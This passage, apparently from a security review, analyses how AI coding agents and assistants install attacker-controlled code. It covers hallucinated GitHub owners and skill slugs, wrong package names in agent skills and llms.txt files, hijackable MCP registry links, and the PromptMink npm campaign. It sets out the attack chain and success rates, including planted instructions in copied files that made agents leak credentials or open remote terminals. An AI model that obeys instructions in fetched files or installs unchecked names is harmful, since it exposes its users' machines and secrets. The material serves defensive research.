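The researchers attribute the gap to training cutoffs, the dates at which the models' training data ends. They report that models named the right owner only for projects older than the model's cutoff. The cutoff is probably the main reason, but it doesn't seem to explain the results for a speech model that a Chinese research group published in the second half of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, still named the owner correctly about a third of the time. The group's earlier models have similar names, so Claude may have inferred the owner from the name.

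The old projects were also much more famous. Each had at least 180,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, while none of the recent ones had more than about 51,000. The study included no old but obscure projects, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of fame. Newer models may know these ten projects, but they will have the same difficulty with projects released after their own cutoffs.

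### Owners that anyone could register

When a model names the wrong repository owner, an attacker can register that account only if nobody holds it. Models named an unclaimed account in 27% of the runs on recent projects (1,602 of 6,000), and the rate for single projects ranged from 2.8% to 58%. The models often gave the project's name as the owner, and the two GPT models did so in almost half of their answers.

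The researchers conclude that an attacker could intercept downloads of each new trending project, across all models, just by registering the project's name as an account, but their results support this for only five of the ten projects. For those five, the models' most common answer was an account anyone could register. For the other five, the most common answer that was available to register ranked between seventh and tenth.

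In 34 to 64% of answers, depending on the model, the owner existed but had nothing to do with the project, and was often a well-known company. An outsider cannot take over such an account, but the user may get the wrong code if the account has a project with the same name. Up to 12% of answers contained a placeholder such as `username` instead of an owner.

If an address doesn't exist, the command fails, as it does with an invented build step, and the agent has a reason to look for the correct address.

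### Whether the agent searches first

Gemini CLI, like Cursor CLI, is a coding agent that developers use from a terminal. The researchers ran Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 times on the ten recent projects, and it searched the web in only about 15% of the runs. It produced an address in 287 runs, and 82% of those addresses were wrong. Of all 500 runs, about 11% gave the right address, 26% gave an address under an account that anyone could register, 21% gave another wrong address and 43% gave no address. Every right address came after a search.

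In the April 2026 version of Cursor CLI, the error rate depended on the model. Two Gemini 3 models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 searched in 59 to 99% of runs, and only 1.5 to 8% of their addresses were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no mistakes in 155 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs. It was right in all of those runs and wrong in all the others, with an average error rate of 71.5%.

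The team then varied the wording of the request, using three models and five recent projects in Cursor CLI, and got 1,381 answers with an address. The addresses were right 93.4% of the time (877 of 939) when the model searched the web first, but wrong 99.1% of the time (438 of 442) when it did not.

The wording affected how often each model searched, and in different directions:

| Request, followed by the project's name | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong |
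|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| "print a shell command to clone" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini. When asked what one project's clone command was, all three models searched in every run. But no wording was safe for every project, and the same question about another project still led to wrong owners about half the time.

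This was not a controlled experiment, because the models chose when to search, but the gap is so large that searching almost certainly caused it. The 99.1% applies only to projects too new to be in the models' training data, since the same kind of models named the owners of famous old projects from memory with few mistakes.

Models can also make errors after searching. Judging by the results for each project, most of these errors involved a single project that shared its name with others. The researchers had not put up any fake projects for the search to find in these runs, but an attacker would have a reason to promote one, as the promoters of the fake Solana service did.

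Updates to the agent can change the results even when the model stays the same. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI searched in 5 to 15% of runs and gave the wrong owner in 65 to 75%. The April version searched in 95% of runs when simply asked to clone the project, and 5.6% of its answers were wrong. When asked to print the command, it was still wrong 90% of the time. Each figure comes from 20 runs on one project, but the difference is too large to be chance.

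### Installing a skill by name

Skills usually come from a marketplace, where a search can match the name a user gives to a skill to download. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Its marketplace, ClawHub, had more than 56,000 skills at the time of the study. Each had a display name for people to read and a separate slug, a short identifier that the installer used.

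When a user asked for a skill, the assistant sometimes turned the request into a slug and installed that directly. Otherwise it searched ClawHub and installed the top result. An attacker could therefore register a slug that assistants were likely to produce, or publish a skill whose description ranked it above the real one. The assistant could also have shown the user a list to choose from, but it never did in the tests.

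The researchers found two common causes of error. Assistants dropped words from the name, especially "skill". Many skills also had a slug very different from their display name, so a user who copied the display name from ClawHub's website gave the assistant no clue to the slug.

The researchers tested 14 skills ten times each on OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 127 of the 140 attempts (90.7%), the assistant chose a slug that had been free for anyone to register. The researchers picked skills whose names had these weaknesses, so this is not the error rate for ClawHub as a whole. One was the marketplace's second most downloaded skill, with 212,000 installs. Four models tried to install it ten times each. None of the 40 attempts succeeded, and 38 went to the same free slug.

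ClawHub's search helped least with three skills that had Chinese documentation. When the request was in English, the real skill did not appear in the top ten results, and all 30 attempts went to an unregistered slug.

Models dropped the word largely because ClawHub's own instructions for assistants repeated "skill" so often that models seemed to treat it as filler. The researchers gave these instructions to six chat models and asked which command an assistant should run. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers. After the researchers replaced "skill" throughout the file, the number fell to 17. Ten of those answers came from Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped the word every time in both tests.

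A newer training cutoff might therefore not fix this error, and testing the model alone might not reveal it. When the researchers removed the instructions and asked for an install command, no model dropped the word, but most invented other commands or download addresses.

### Asking which skill to install

Users may also describe what they need and ask the agent to recommend a skill. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 15,000 such requests to 12 combinations of models and agents. They took 5,000 from developer forums and based the rest on the descriptions of real skills. They counted a name as invented only if it appeared in none of the skill collections they checked and in no skill file they could find on GitHub.

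Depending on the system, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct skill names it recommended did not exist. The average was 29.4% for requests based on real skills and 43.1% for forum questions, many of which had no matching skill. These rates can be misleading because they count each name once and leave out requests for which the system named no skill. Claude Code's rate was 34.6%, but it named no skill for 90.9% of the requests and invented only 81 distinct names.

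All but one of the systems could search the web, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that searching does not solve the problem. Models often invent a skill name by describing a task or borrowing the name of a well-known program. A search for those words finds plenty of pages, but they don't show whether a skill has that name. By contrast, a search for a GitHub project usually leads to its page, whose address contains the owner's name.

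This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test the same system with and without search, so it can't show how much searching helped. The kind of search may also matter. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 6.5%, with its built-in search, but its rate was 23 to 26% inside two agents that used a different search tool.

As with package names, the models often repeated the names they invented. When the researchers repeated 500 of the requests ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name 7.8 times out of ten on average. They calculate that an attacker who registered the 500 most frequent names would cover 57% of the invented recommendations across seven systems. The share would probably be lower for new requests, because the researchers chose the names and measured their coverage on the same answers.

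They also published a harmless skill under one of the invented names. Claude Code recommended the skill. When they told it to go ahead, it found the skill on GitHub and installed it.

Giving four small open models the names of the ten real skills closest to each request cut the average rate at which they invented skills from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-protected system named the right skill only about one time in six. Like an existence check, such a list stops helping once it includes an attacker's skill.

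### From a wrong name to a compromised computer

The HalluSquatting researchers tested the whole attack on a project that lets people use AirPods with non-Apple devices. They registered the account that models most often guessed as the project's owner and put a copy of the project there. They then checked whether instructions in the copied files could make a coding assistant do harm, such as sending stored credentials or the user's conversation to an outside server.

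They ran similar tests with a copied skill on OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. In some tests, they tried to give an outside computer control of the user's terminal. Ranges in the table below cover different kinds of harm or, for Cursor, two models.

| Assistant and model | Attempts per test | Fetched the copy | Fetched it and did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 Codex) | 20 | 35% | 20–25% |
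| Cursor CLI (Grok Code) | 20 | 85% | 30% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5) | 20 | 50% | 20–35% |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (GPT-4.1) | 20 | 35% | 35% |
| Cline (KAT-Coder-Pro V1) | 20 | 55% | 45% |
| Windsurf (SWE-1.5) | 20 | 100% | 65% |
| OpenClaw (GPT-5.4 Codex) | 10 | 100% | 40–100% |
| OpenClaw (Claude Opus 4.6) | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 10 | 100% | 100% |

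Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the files and acted on them right after the download. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot did so only after an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project. None of the coding assistants refused because of what the files contained. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex inspected the skill's scripts fully and sometimes refused to run them, which explains the 40%.

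With only 20 attempts, a result of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 42%. The figures for the three personal assistants also combine two separate steps. The researchers first measured how often each assistant installed a harmless public copy of the skill, then altered the skill on their own machine and measured what the assistant did with it.

All the tests of coding assistants used the same project, which was unusually favourable to an attacker. The account that the researchers registered made up 57% of the six models' answers on average. For the ten recent projects in the main experiment, no single answer exceeded about 35%, so attacks on those would probably have succeeded less often. In another test of Cursor CLI with a Grok model, only 28% of the answers named the registered account, while in the table the agent fetched the copy in 17 of 20 attempts. The two tests used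 different versions of Cursor CLI.

The researchers describe their findings as a likely lower bound on real exposure. That is reasonable for the planted instructions, since a determined attacker could write better ones. It is less convincing for the rate of wrong names, because the researchers chose new projects and gave the models only each project's name. A model doesn't have to guess when a developer gives it the full address copied from the project's page, and the study doesn't estimate how many developers do that. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table.

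The copied skills were publicly available on ClawHub during the tests, so other users could have installed them by mistake. A count of such installs could have given better evidence of real exposure, but the paper doesn't include one.

### What the companies did

SecurityWeek's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026) reports that the researchers notified the affected companies before publication and withheld details that attackers could reuse. The research paper lists the makers of Windsurf and Copilot among the companies the researchers still intended to inform.

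Most of those who replied, from February to May 2026, placed the problem outside their security programmes. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the AI tools. Cursor and OpenAI judged the attack ineligible for a security reward, and OpenClaw wrote that its rules assume users trust the skills they install. Anthropic and xAI referred the researchers to their teams for model behaviour. NanoClaw's developers replied that the attack stayed inside the isolated environment where the assistant runs. None of these respondents disputed that the attack works. Google opened a bug report, and Cline promised to consider warnings or other safeguards.

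ClawHub agreed that wrong names are a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving the riskiest ones. It also argued that registering a slug is not enough for an attack, because it scans skills and blocks malicious releases. The study didn't test these defenses, since all the skills it published were harmless.

The security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in early 2026 were malicious, according to Unit 42. ClawHub later used three scanners, and IT Brief UK reports that in 81.9% of their positive findings, only one of the three flagged the skill. This could mean that each scanner catches threats the others miss, or that many of the findings are false alarms.

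ClawHub has since made owners more visible. It added the owner's name to search results so that users can tell similar skills apart, according to its May 18 release notes, *0.16.0* (2026). In May, the install command in OpenClaw's documentation had only a slug, but by July it also included the owner. The documentation doesn't connect the change to the study.

When the command includes the owner, an agent that drops a word from the slug no longer ends up with a skill from whoever registered the shorter name. But the agent now has to get the owner right too, as it does on GitHub, and it could still copy the wrong owner from the search results. No published test appears to have repeated the experiment with the new commands.

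Owner labels also help only if the marketplace enforces them. In June 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in how ClawHub handled the names of plugins, another kind of add-on. VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* lists plugins that outside developers published under prefixes such as `@openclaw`. Developers can ask ClawHub's staff to review a misleading name, according to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, but an agent may have installed the plugin by then.

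### Registries of MCP servers

Agents also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to other software and data. An MCP server is a program that provides these tools, such as one for reading a database or sending email. Users find servers in public registries and add them to their agent's configuration, so a wrong registry entry can mislead an agent even if the model invents nothing.

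In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025), who also measured references in AI-written code, collected 67,057 servers from six of these registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries only list servers and link to files elsewhere, and more than 99% of the servers they listed were on GitHub.

These four registries still listed 1,379 servers whose links were dead. For 212 of them, the GitHub account name was free to register, so an attacker could have put a new server at the old address and inherited the listing. Another 304 links worked only because GitHub redirected them from a renamed account whose old name was free, so an attacker could have taken over those links too.

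Together, these cases make up about 1% of the four registries' listings. Some servers appear in more than one registry, so the number of distinct servers is probably lower. Li and Gao checked only whether the account names were free, and GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular addresses. They did not take over any servers or report that anyone else had.

The researchers also found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm that shared a base name but had different additions, such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages were maintained by different developers. Most of these packages may be honest alternatives, since anyone can write a connector for a popular service, but neither a user nor an agent can tell from the name which one is official.

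Some developers had also published their GitHub access tokens in the setup examples on mcp.so, one of the registries. The researchers found nine, five of which still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have modified the genuine server without changing its name or address. The registry didn't reply to the researchers' report, but when they checked again, they found only one token, which had expired.

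The study infers from the registries' listings that their checks are weak. The researchers submitted no servers of their own, so they did not test what a registry would reject. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists as a threat registries that accept servers without verifying who registers them, but it doesn't measure how common they are. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers that were reachable over the internet in July 2026 and found no consistent security check before they went online. That study concerns the servers, so it doesn't show whether the registries have removed the dead and redirected links found in 2025.

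## Files written for AI agents that name packages nobody owns

Web search usually kept agents from naming the wrong owner of a GitHub project, but it helps only if the text they find is correct. In two cases from 2026, an agent could request a package that did not exist because its instructions contained the wrong name. One case began with agent skills on GitHub, and the other concerned documentation that large companies publish for AI systems on their websites.

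### One commit with 47 skills

On October 17, 2025, one commit added 47 agent skills to a public GitHub repository. Charlie Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, attributes the text to a language model and sees no sign that a person reviewed it. At least two of the skills, one for modernizing React projects and one for upgrading dependencies, contained instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`, but nobody had ever published a package under that name.

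React is a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. When a new version changes how developers have to write something, they can update their old code with a program called a codemod. The invented name combines the names of two real tools: `jscodeshift`, which runs codemods of any kind, and `react-codemod`, the React team's own collection. The commands also included file paths that followed the layout of real codemods, so they would have looked right even to someone who knew the tools.

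Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name during a wider search. In July 2025 he began collecting `npx` commands from the documentation and scripts of npm packages and checking whether the packages existed. Many did not. The missing names weren't necessarily all invented, because `npx` can also run a command from a package the project has already installed, and the command's name may differ from the package's. Such a command works for the project's developers, who have the package installed. On a computer without it, `npx` looks in the registry for a package with the command's name and downloads it if a stranger has registered one.

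In December he extended the search to GitHub and found `react-codeshift` in more than 200 repositories. He registered the name on January 14, 2026, and published a harmless placeholder. An attacker's changes would have been hard to notice, because the command gave the tool the project's source folder to rewrite and a user would have expected files to change.

### From one repository to 237

By the day of the registration, the name was in 237 repositories, and Eriksen traces all of them to the one commit. About 100 were forks (linked copies of a whole repository) with the skill still in its original folder. One user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and a few people had moved the file to other folders. Some people had edited the text without checking the name. Somebody had translated it into Japanese, and one copy used `bunx` instead of `npx`, which was just as dangerous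 because `bunx` also fetches packages from npm.

The figure of 237 is the number of repositories that contained the package's name. Making a fork takes one click and copies every file, so many of the owners may never have opened the skill, let alone chosen the package. Eriksen found no major projects among the copies. Some later reports wrongly said that 237 repositories had downloaded the package. The number of downloads was much smaller.

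A correction to the original skill does not reach the copies unless their owners update them. The first skill's author had apparently corrected it by March 7, 2026. On that date, Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated security audit, described the skill as running `jscodeshift` and another real tool. A republished copy that Snyk audited on February 16 also used `jscodeshift`, but a fork that has not been updated since 2025 still contains the invented command. Snyk rated even the corrected skill a medium risk because it downloads conversion scripts from GitHub and runs them.

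Registering the name protected everyone at once, including users of abandoned copies. Such a registration would be harder to keep on PyPI, whose maintainers remove empty packages that only reserve a name.

Later models trained on the copies could also learn the name and suggest it without reading any skill. But model developers often remove duplicates from their training data, so a hundred identical forks may have little more influence than one.

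### Twelve downloads in five days

npm recorded about 74 downloads of `react-codeshift` on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to registry mirrors and security scanners. In his experience, a newly claimed name gets 60 to 100 such downloads on the first day and none afterwards. He therefore concludes that the later ones came from agents following the skill.

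The comparison is sensible, although he gives no figures for the other packages. Agents are the most likely source of the twelve, because the skill was written for them, but the numbers don't prove it. Some may have come from people who read the skill and typed the command themselves, or from a scanner that came back. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, a later article from the same company, states as fact that agents were the source.

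Eriksen also describes an agent answering "yes" to the `npx` prompt to install a missing package, though `npx` often skips that prompt when an agent runs it.

### How websites use llms.txt

Users have more reason to trust a supplier's own documentation than a skill, which anyone can write. Many companies now publish a version of their documentation for AI systems in a file called llms.txt, a convention that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed in September 2024.

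Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) describes llms.txt as a file in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. The file opens with a title and a one-paragraph summary, followed by lists of the site's important pages with a short note on each. It usually sits at the top level of the website. Some sites add a fuller version called llms-full.txt.

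No standards body has adopted the llms.txt format, but Anthropic publishes an llms.txt for its own documentation. Google added a check for the file to Lighthouse, its website testing tool, in May 2026, according to *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a report from a Japanese security news site.

In practice, the files vary a great deal. Common Crawl, which archives the public web, found 584,107 of them in July 2026. Website plugins had produced two thirds, and only half followed the proposed structure. Its full report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, adds that 44.9% advertise an endpoint for agents to use, which the proposal never mentions. Software companies often include setup instructions with the exact install commands, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* explains. This saves an agent from reading the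 whole manual, but one wrong line can lead straight to an install.

### Unowned names on 120 corporate sites

In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported how often such lines point to a package or domain that anyone could claim. They started from about 15,000 companies, including defence contractors, large technology firms and members of the Fortune 500. They collected llms.txt and llms-full.txt files from 6,214 live domains and looked up the packages and domains named in the setup instructions. The instructions on 120 sites, about 2% of the total, named at least one that had no owner.

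The missing packages belonged to six registries, including PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. The other references pointed to expired domains and abandoned addresses on the hosting platforms Render, Vercel, Fly and Netlify. These platforms give each customer a subdomain of the platform's domain, and another customer can take it once it is given up, as with owner names on GitHub.

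Published accounts, including TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, agree on the 120 sites but differ on some of the other figures. 三村 and Tom's Hardware give one set. The other set appears in a consultant's article, *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026), and in a news report that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*.

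| | 三村 and Tom's Hardware | Schneier and Heaton |
|---|---|---|
| Files collected | 8,565 | 8,265 |
| References without an owner | At least 237, including domains | 227 install commands (Heaton only) |
| First response from a test package | Four minutes | Within an hour |

The higher file count is probably right, because Tom's Hardware quotes Pandex's own account and the detailed Japanese summary matches it. The 237 and the 227 may both be correct if the first includes domains and the second only commands, or one may be a misprint. The 237 is unrelated to the number of repositories that contained `react-codeshift`. The reported times are consistent, because 三村 describes a first response after four minutes from one Fortune 500 company and another within the hour from a second.

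### Tracing the installs to coding agents

To find out whether anyone followed these instructions, Hertz's team registered a handful of the missing package names and published harmless packages under them. Each package contacted the team's server whenever a computer ran it. After the first two responses, the team received a few dozen more, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups.

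The packages also recorded their chain of parent processes, which is the program that started them, the program that started that one, and so on. When a coding agent opens a command shell that starts pip, and pip runs a script from the package, the script can trace this chain back to the agent. The recorded chains led to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research.

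This is much better evidence than a download count because it identifies the program behind an install, but it doesn't show where the agent got the name. The agent may have taken it from the llms.txt file, an ordinary documentation page with the same mistake, the user's request, or a dependency list already in the project. The published accounts also leave out how many of the responses had an agent in the chain.

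The first response, which came after four minutes, could have been a routine security check unless its chain led to an agent. Scanners and mirrors fetch a new package almost as soon as it appears, as they did on the first day of `react-codeshift`, and some scanners run the package to see what it does. A large company may well have such a scanner on its own network.

The same team also ran a laboratory test with five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents. In some runs, according to 三村, the task gave only the vendor's name, and the agent found the official documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package. So an agent can go from a supplier's website to installing a stranger's code without anyone pointing it to the file. The accounts don't identify the models or give the share of runs in which this happened.

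The team stole no data and did not try to keep access to any machine. It has withheld the affected companies' names because they are still correcting their files, so outsiders can't yet check which instructions were wrong. According to Schneier's excerpt, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to requests for comment before the first press report.

### The Clerk package

In one case, an outsider had registered the missing name before the researchers found it. Clerk, which provides login systems for other companies' websites, had documentation for agents that referred to a command from its own package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`. The command and the package have different names, so an agent that passed the command to `npx` on a computer without the package would have requested from npm a package named after the command. The outsider's package had that name, and when installed it sent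 information about the computer to an outside server.

Clerk's instructions confused the name of a command with the name of a package, as also happened with `huggingface-cli`. This mistake can happen without a model inventing a name, and there is no sign that an AI wrote the instructions. After the researchers reported the problem, Clerk corrected the instructions to name the package that contains the command.

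三村 and Tom's Hardware treat the outsider's package as malware. The published description mentions only information about the computer, not passwords, and reports no victims. Researchers who look for dependency confusion sometimes publish packages that send back data in a similar way, so the motive is uncertain. The publisher may not have read Clerk's documentation, since anyone could guess that people would type the command. Either way, the name would have passed an existence check, and Clerk's own documentation directed readers to it.

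The file's length helps explain how such a line survives. Fern's *Clerk — Agent Score* (2026), an automated check of Clerk's documentation, measured one llms.txt file at 297,392 characters and 2,459 links on April 2, 2026. Nobody is likely to proofread that regularly. The check tested ten of the links and all worked, but testing links doesn't verify the package names in commands. Fern also warned that most agents would cut the file off because it was longer than 100,000 characters, so an agent may miss a wrong command that appears late in the file.

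### Why official instructions point to nothing

Hertz distinguishes these errors from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. An honest employee may have written the line that names the package or domain, and it may have been correct at the time. The danger begins when the package or domain loses its owner, or when somebody else claims a name that never had one.

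Heaton and Tom's Hardware list several ordinary causes, and the earlier cases add others.

| Cause | How the reference ends up without an owner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed project | The instructions keep the old name, or a planned name that the project never adopted | A package that its developers released under a longer name |
| Command used as a package name | The command is real, but its package has another name | Clerk; `huggingface-cli` |
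| Internal package | The package exists only in the company's own registry | PyTorch's `torchtriton`, before the attack |
| Abandoned service | The company stops paying for a domain or hosting address | A setup script on an expired domain |
| Placeholder or typing error | The author expects readers to replace the text, or nobody notices the mistake | The example domains in 349 agent skills |
| Generated text | A model invents a plausible name | `react-codeshift` |

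The accounts don't break down the 237 references by cause, so the study can't show how much of the problem comes from AI-written documentation.

Heaton includes package names that lapse after a project is abandoned, but lapsing is mainly a risk for domains, which the owner has to keep renewing. A package name usually stays with an inactive project and becomes available only if the owner deletes the package. An instruction to install an internal package is right for the company's staff but wrong for its customers, so a colleague who tests the command on an office computer will see it work and miss the error.

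Heaton exaggerates the difference between developers and agents in arguing that all these mistakes used to be harmless. Heaton says a developer who got an error would look for the real package, while an agent runs whatever the documentation names. But an agent also gets an error if the name is unregistered, and it may also look for the right package. Once an attacker has registered the name, a person who pastes the command installs the attacker's package too. Agents do change how many of these commands get run and how likely it is that someone who knows the product will notice an odd name.

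### Files that almost nobody reads

There is good evidence that most llms.txt files go unread. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, examined traffic to 137,000 domains in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*. It found that 28% of the domains published an llms.txt file, and that 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Bots made 96% of the requests that did arrive, but only 19.5% of requests came from named AI tools. Another 12% came from companies and researchers studying llms.txt.

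AI bots also never requested an llms.txt from a site that didn't have one. They evidently don't check each new site for the file, and probably find it through a link. This contradicts the common description of llms.txt as the first thing an agent reads on a site.

So for most publishers, a wrong line in the file will have no consequences. But the average covers every kind of website, and an attacker is interested in the few whose files explain how to install software. About 1,150 of the files in the Ahrefs sample did get a visit that month. Among the named AI tools, only OpenAI's crawler GPTBot visited more often than Claude Code, which ranked ahead of every AI search engine and assistant. A coding agent that fetches the file can run its install commands within seconds.

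webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) makes the point from the attacker's side: it is enough for one agent, working for one customer, to trust the file once. An attacker who has registered the name loses nothing by waiting months for that agent.

Mistakes in llms.txt can also last because people rarely read the file. If somebody defaces a company's home page, customers notice within minutes. By contrast, webhosting.today observes that people don't browse llms.txt, monitoring services don't check it, and the marketing department doesn't reread it after publication. The article is mainly about attackers who break in and edit the file, but honest errors can go unnoticed for the same reasons.

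Traffic to llms.txt may also understate how many agents encounter the wrong command, since companies often repeat the same instructions on ordinary documentation pages. This could explain why a handful of test packages drew dozens of responses even though so few llms.txt files get any visitors. The team may also have chosen names from heavily used products. The 237 copies of a file naming `react-codeshift` led to at most four downloads a day after the first day.

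Common Crawl found that 2.54% of the files, nearly 15,000, were on parked domains, which had no real content but advertised themselves to agents. An agent that follows an old link to a lapsed domain may therefore find a file written for agents.

### Who should check the names

Heaton gives most of the responsibility to companies that use agents. He says they should require a person's approval before an agent installs anything, and he calls this the single control that closes the path. But he also writes that nobody who reads an unfamiliar install line thinks to check who owns the name. The experiment in which Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the openly dangerous commands supports his claim that people don't check.

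His advice about lockfiles also falls short, because a lockfile keeps new packages out only if the agent has to install strictly from it. An ordinary `npm install` with a new name adds an entry, and `npx` can run a package without changing the project. Giving agents fewer permissions is more dependable because it limits the damage even when nobody notices the wrong name.

Looking up a package before installing it would often help. Durnas recommends checking who published it and when, and giving little weight to download counts, since malicious packages get downloaded too. A package newer than the instructions that name it is a warning sign. But a user rarely knows when a line in llms.txt was written, and a supplier's genuine new package would look just as recent.

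The makers of agents are better placed than their users to prevent bad installs, because they can build a check into every install, and one change would protect customers of all suppliers. However, they cannot know which package a supplier meant. An agent could compare the package's owner with the company whose documentation it is reading, but documentation often recommends other people's tools, so many correct installs would fail that test.

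The publisher does know. A company that tells customers to install something should be mainly responsible for the name, since it made the mistake and can easily correct it. Heaton estimates that reading through the file takes ten minutes. That is optimistic for a file as long as Clerk's, but a short program could extract every install command and domain and look them up. The program would have to check who owns each name, because checking only that the name exists would not have caught Clerk's mistake. It would have to run regularly, because domains expire. If the wrong name is still unregistered, the company could also register it to protect anyone who has an old copy of the instructions.

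The check should also fetch the file the way an agent does. In September 2026, a probe of the websites of 100 cybersecurity companies and organizations found llms.txt on about a third (ai.rud.is, 2026). Eight sites refused the automated request. When the probe retried under the names of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, the results varied by site. A publisher that opens the file in a browser may therefore get a different response than its customers' agents do.

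This arrangement works for Clerk or a Fortune 500 company, which has one official copy of its documentation and staff to maintain it. For a skill with hundreds of forks, the original author can correct only one repository, and many of the other owners have probably forgotten they have a copy. In that case, only a check by the agent at installation covers every version of the file.

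## Malicious packages built to be chosen by AI assistants

An attacker can publish a package that an assistant is likely to pick, or write instructions that change what it picks, without waiting for a mistake in a model's answer or a supplier's documentation. Security companies have described several campaigns this way, sometimes with little evidence beyond the packages' names.

Their reports tend to merge three claims: that a name looks like a model's invention, that models produce or choose it, and that victims installed the package because of a model. Anyone can judge whether a name looks invented, but people also shorten and guess names. To show that models produce or choose it, somebody has to give them ordinary requests that don't mention the name and publish the answers. To show that a model caused an install, an investigator needs a record from the victim's side, such as a session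 log where the name first appears in the model's output and then in an install command. The process chains that Hertz's team recorded identify only the program that ran the install.

Download counts aren't conclusive, partly because attackers can inflate them. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes an npm package whose publishers uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours. The package had more than 30,000 downloads by the time they added malicious code three days later.

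The published evidence for three campaigns is uneven:

| Campaign | The name looks invented | Models produce or choose it | A model led to installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMink, from September 2025 | Not claimed | Probably, in two known cases | Probably, in the same two cases |
| npm wave, August 2026 | Claimed, but most names match one company's internal packages | Not tested | No evidence |
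| `unused-imports`, 2025 | Yes, but it is also a common short form | Claimed without evidence | Claimed without evidence |

### PromptMink

In September 2025, attackers began publishing npm packages for cryptocurrency developers in two layers. The packages in the upper layer served as bait. They had some working functions and contained no malicious code. Their dependencies included many popular libraries, along with a few packages that the attackers had written to steal files. Anyone who installed the bait also installed those packages.

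*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign that the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink. The company tracked 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

The two layers made the campaign hard to stop. On October 7, 2025, npm removed the first malicious dependency. The attackers published a replacement with identical code the same day, then updated a bait package to use it. The bait package kept its name, history and any reputation it had built up.

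At first the malware searched the project folder for configuration files, which often contain passwords and keys, and sent them to a server. By March 2026 it could also copy whole projects and open remote access to Windows and Linux computers. The first versions were in obfuscated JavaScript, which is deliberately hard to read, but they were still detected and removed. The attackers then moved the code into executable files, which language models can't easily read. One such change increased a package's size from 5.1 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes.

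ReversingLabs attributes PromptMink to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group it had earlier linked to fake job interviews in which developers ran malicious test code. It bases the attribution on similarities such as the hosting platform, the server addresses, the cryptocurrency targets and the months of work on a single package.

### Who the packages were for

Pezo suggests that the real targets might have been coding agents looking for a package to fit their task. Part of the evidence is that each package had a README, the description file that a registry displays, full of boasts about how well the package worked. Those boasts could sway an agent comparing packages, but people also advertise software to other people this way, and Pezo doesn't report any text addressed to a model.

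Two cases of use are known. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that it had created a cryptocurrency token and that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. On February 28, a commit that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author added the same package to a cryptocurrency trading agent, apparently a hackathon project.

The bot's post gives a reason for choosing the package, but the bot's owner could have suggested it, and models' explanations of their own behaviour aren't always accurate. The co-author line shows that Claude helped make the commit, but not whether Claude found the package or the developer asked for it by name. Pezo's account includes no session log that would settle this.

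Pezo also writes that the group's packages have fooled coding agents more successfully than people. Two cases can't support that comparison without a count of the people who installed the packages.

Some of the other evidence shows that the attackers used AI to write the malware, as the makers of the Montana Empire phishing kit did, but not that they wrote it for AI to install. One README still contained a model's offer to obfuscate that file too, and comments in the code look machine-written.

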